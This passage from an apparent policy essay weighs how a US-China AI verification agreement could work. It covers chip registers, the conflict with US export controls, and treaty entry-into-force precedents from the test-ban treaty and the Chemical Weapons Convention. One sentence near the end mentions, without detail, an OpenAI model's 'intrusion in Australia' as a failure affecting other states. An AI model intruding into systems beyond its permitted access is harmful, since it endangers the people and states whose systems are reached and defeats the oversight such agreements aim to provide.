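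The Chinese government sounds keener on international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. He had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. However, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting described no specific safety mechanism, and supporting human control is much easier than opening a data centre's logs to inspection.

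China may find domestic reporting easier than the United States does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the world's most extensive and detailed, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Chinese officials therefore already collect some of the information an agreement would require. They would still have to decide how much to give to Washington.

### Export controls would come up anyway

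In November, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The new rule requires operators to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen.

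The rule makes it harder to persuade China to join a chip register. If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right, an honest Chinese declaration would include hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States had tried to keep out of China, and their serial numbers could help American investigators find the suppliers.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. That is sensible for a discussion of testing methods, but an agreement based on chip inventories would have to address them. The two sides would need at least a promise that nobody could use the declarations to enforce export controls, perhaps with an amnesty for chips already in China. Congress would probably strongly oppose this. A duty to declare only training runs would be easier to negotiate, but Daley's secretariat would then have no inventory to check the declarations against.

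US and Chinese researchers are still working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines checks based on human oversight, cryptographic proofs and computing infrastructure, and calls for joint research that both sides can trust. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, reports that unofficial talks between experts have continued despite growing political tension. These contacts could produce a workable design, but they cannot commit either government to using it.

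### The danger of a list that nobody can shorten

The test-ban treaty shows that requiring every important state to join can keep an agreement from taking effect. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

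A long list makes failure likely even if each country is well disposed. If each of the 44 had an independent 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so is:

0.98^44 ≈ 41 per cent

The test-ban monitoring went ahead anyway, but AI negotiators could not count on the same result. A seismometer can detect a nuclear test in another country, but a meter records nothing about a country that refuses to install one.

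One alternative is to count compute instead of countries. An agreement might take effect when states with half the world's AI compute had ratified it. On Epoch AI's figures, all the countries outside the United States together have 28 per cent, so any requirement above that would give the United States a veto. China could block the agreement only if the requirement were above 90 per cent, and would probably see the formula as an American rule presented as a neutral one.

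The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better precedent. It needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect, which it did in April 1997. The United States ratified four days earlier, when staying out would have left it without a say in the new organisation and exposed its chemical companies to trade restrictions. An AI agreement could likewise start with any group of states, but it would put pressure on the leading AI states only if they had something to lose by staying outside. The United States has little to fear from a group that lacks its chips and models, so a small agreement that takes effect when Washington and Beijing both ratify still looks more useful than a large one without them.

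### What everyone else would get

States without frontier developers would gain evidence that did not come only from the American or Chinese government. They might also hear sooner about failures that affected them, such as the OpenAI model's intrusion in Australia.

A country paying the lowest rate on the UN scale, 0.001 per cent, would contribute $1,390 a year to a budget the size of the CTBTO's. A country with no large data centres would also have few secrets to disclose. Many governments would probably join on these terms, especially if membership included training and help with interpreting the data. Their membership would make the system more legitimate but would not improve its coverage much.

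The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia would matter more, because they host data centres or handle large shipments of AI hardware. They could also lose more by taking part, since customers might move to a country with fewer reporting requirements. Priority access to chips could persuade them to report, but the countries that control the supply would have to offer it. The United States might then prefer to receive the reports privately and not share them.

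Regulators in large markets can also obtain data from developers that sell there. The EU, for example, requires these developers to report large models, wherever they train them. It could change its confidentiality rules and share a limited version of those reports with other states without waiting for the United States or China to sign an agreement. The reports would still leave out military projects and models that companies keep for their own use.
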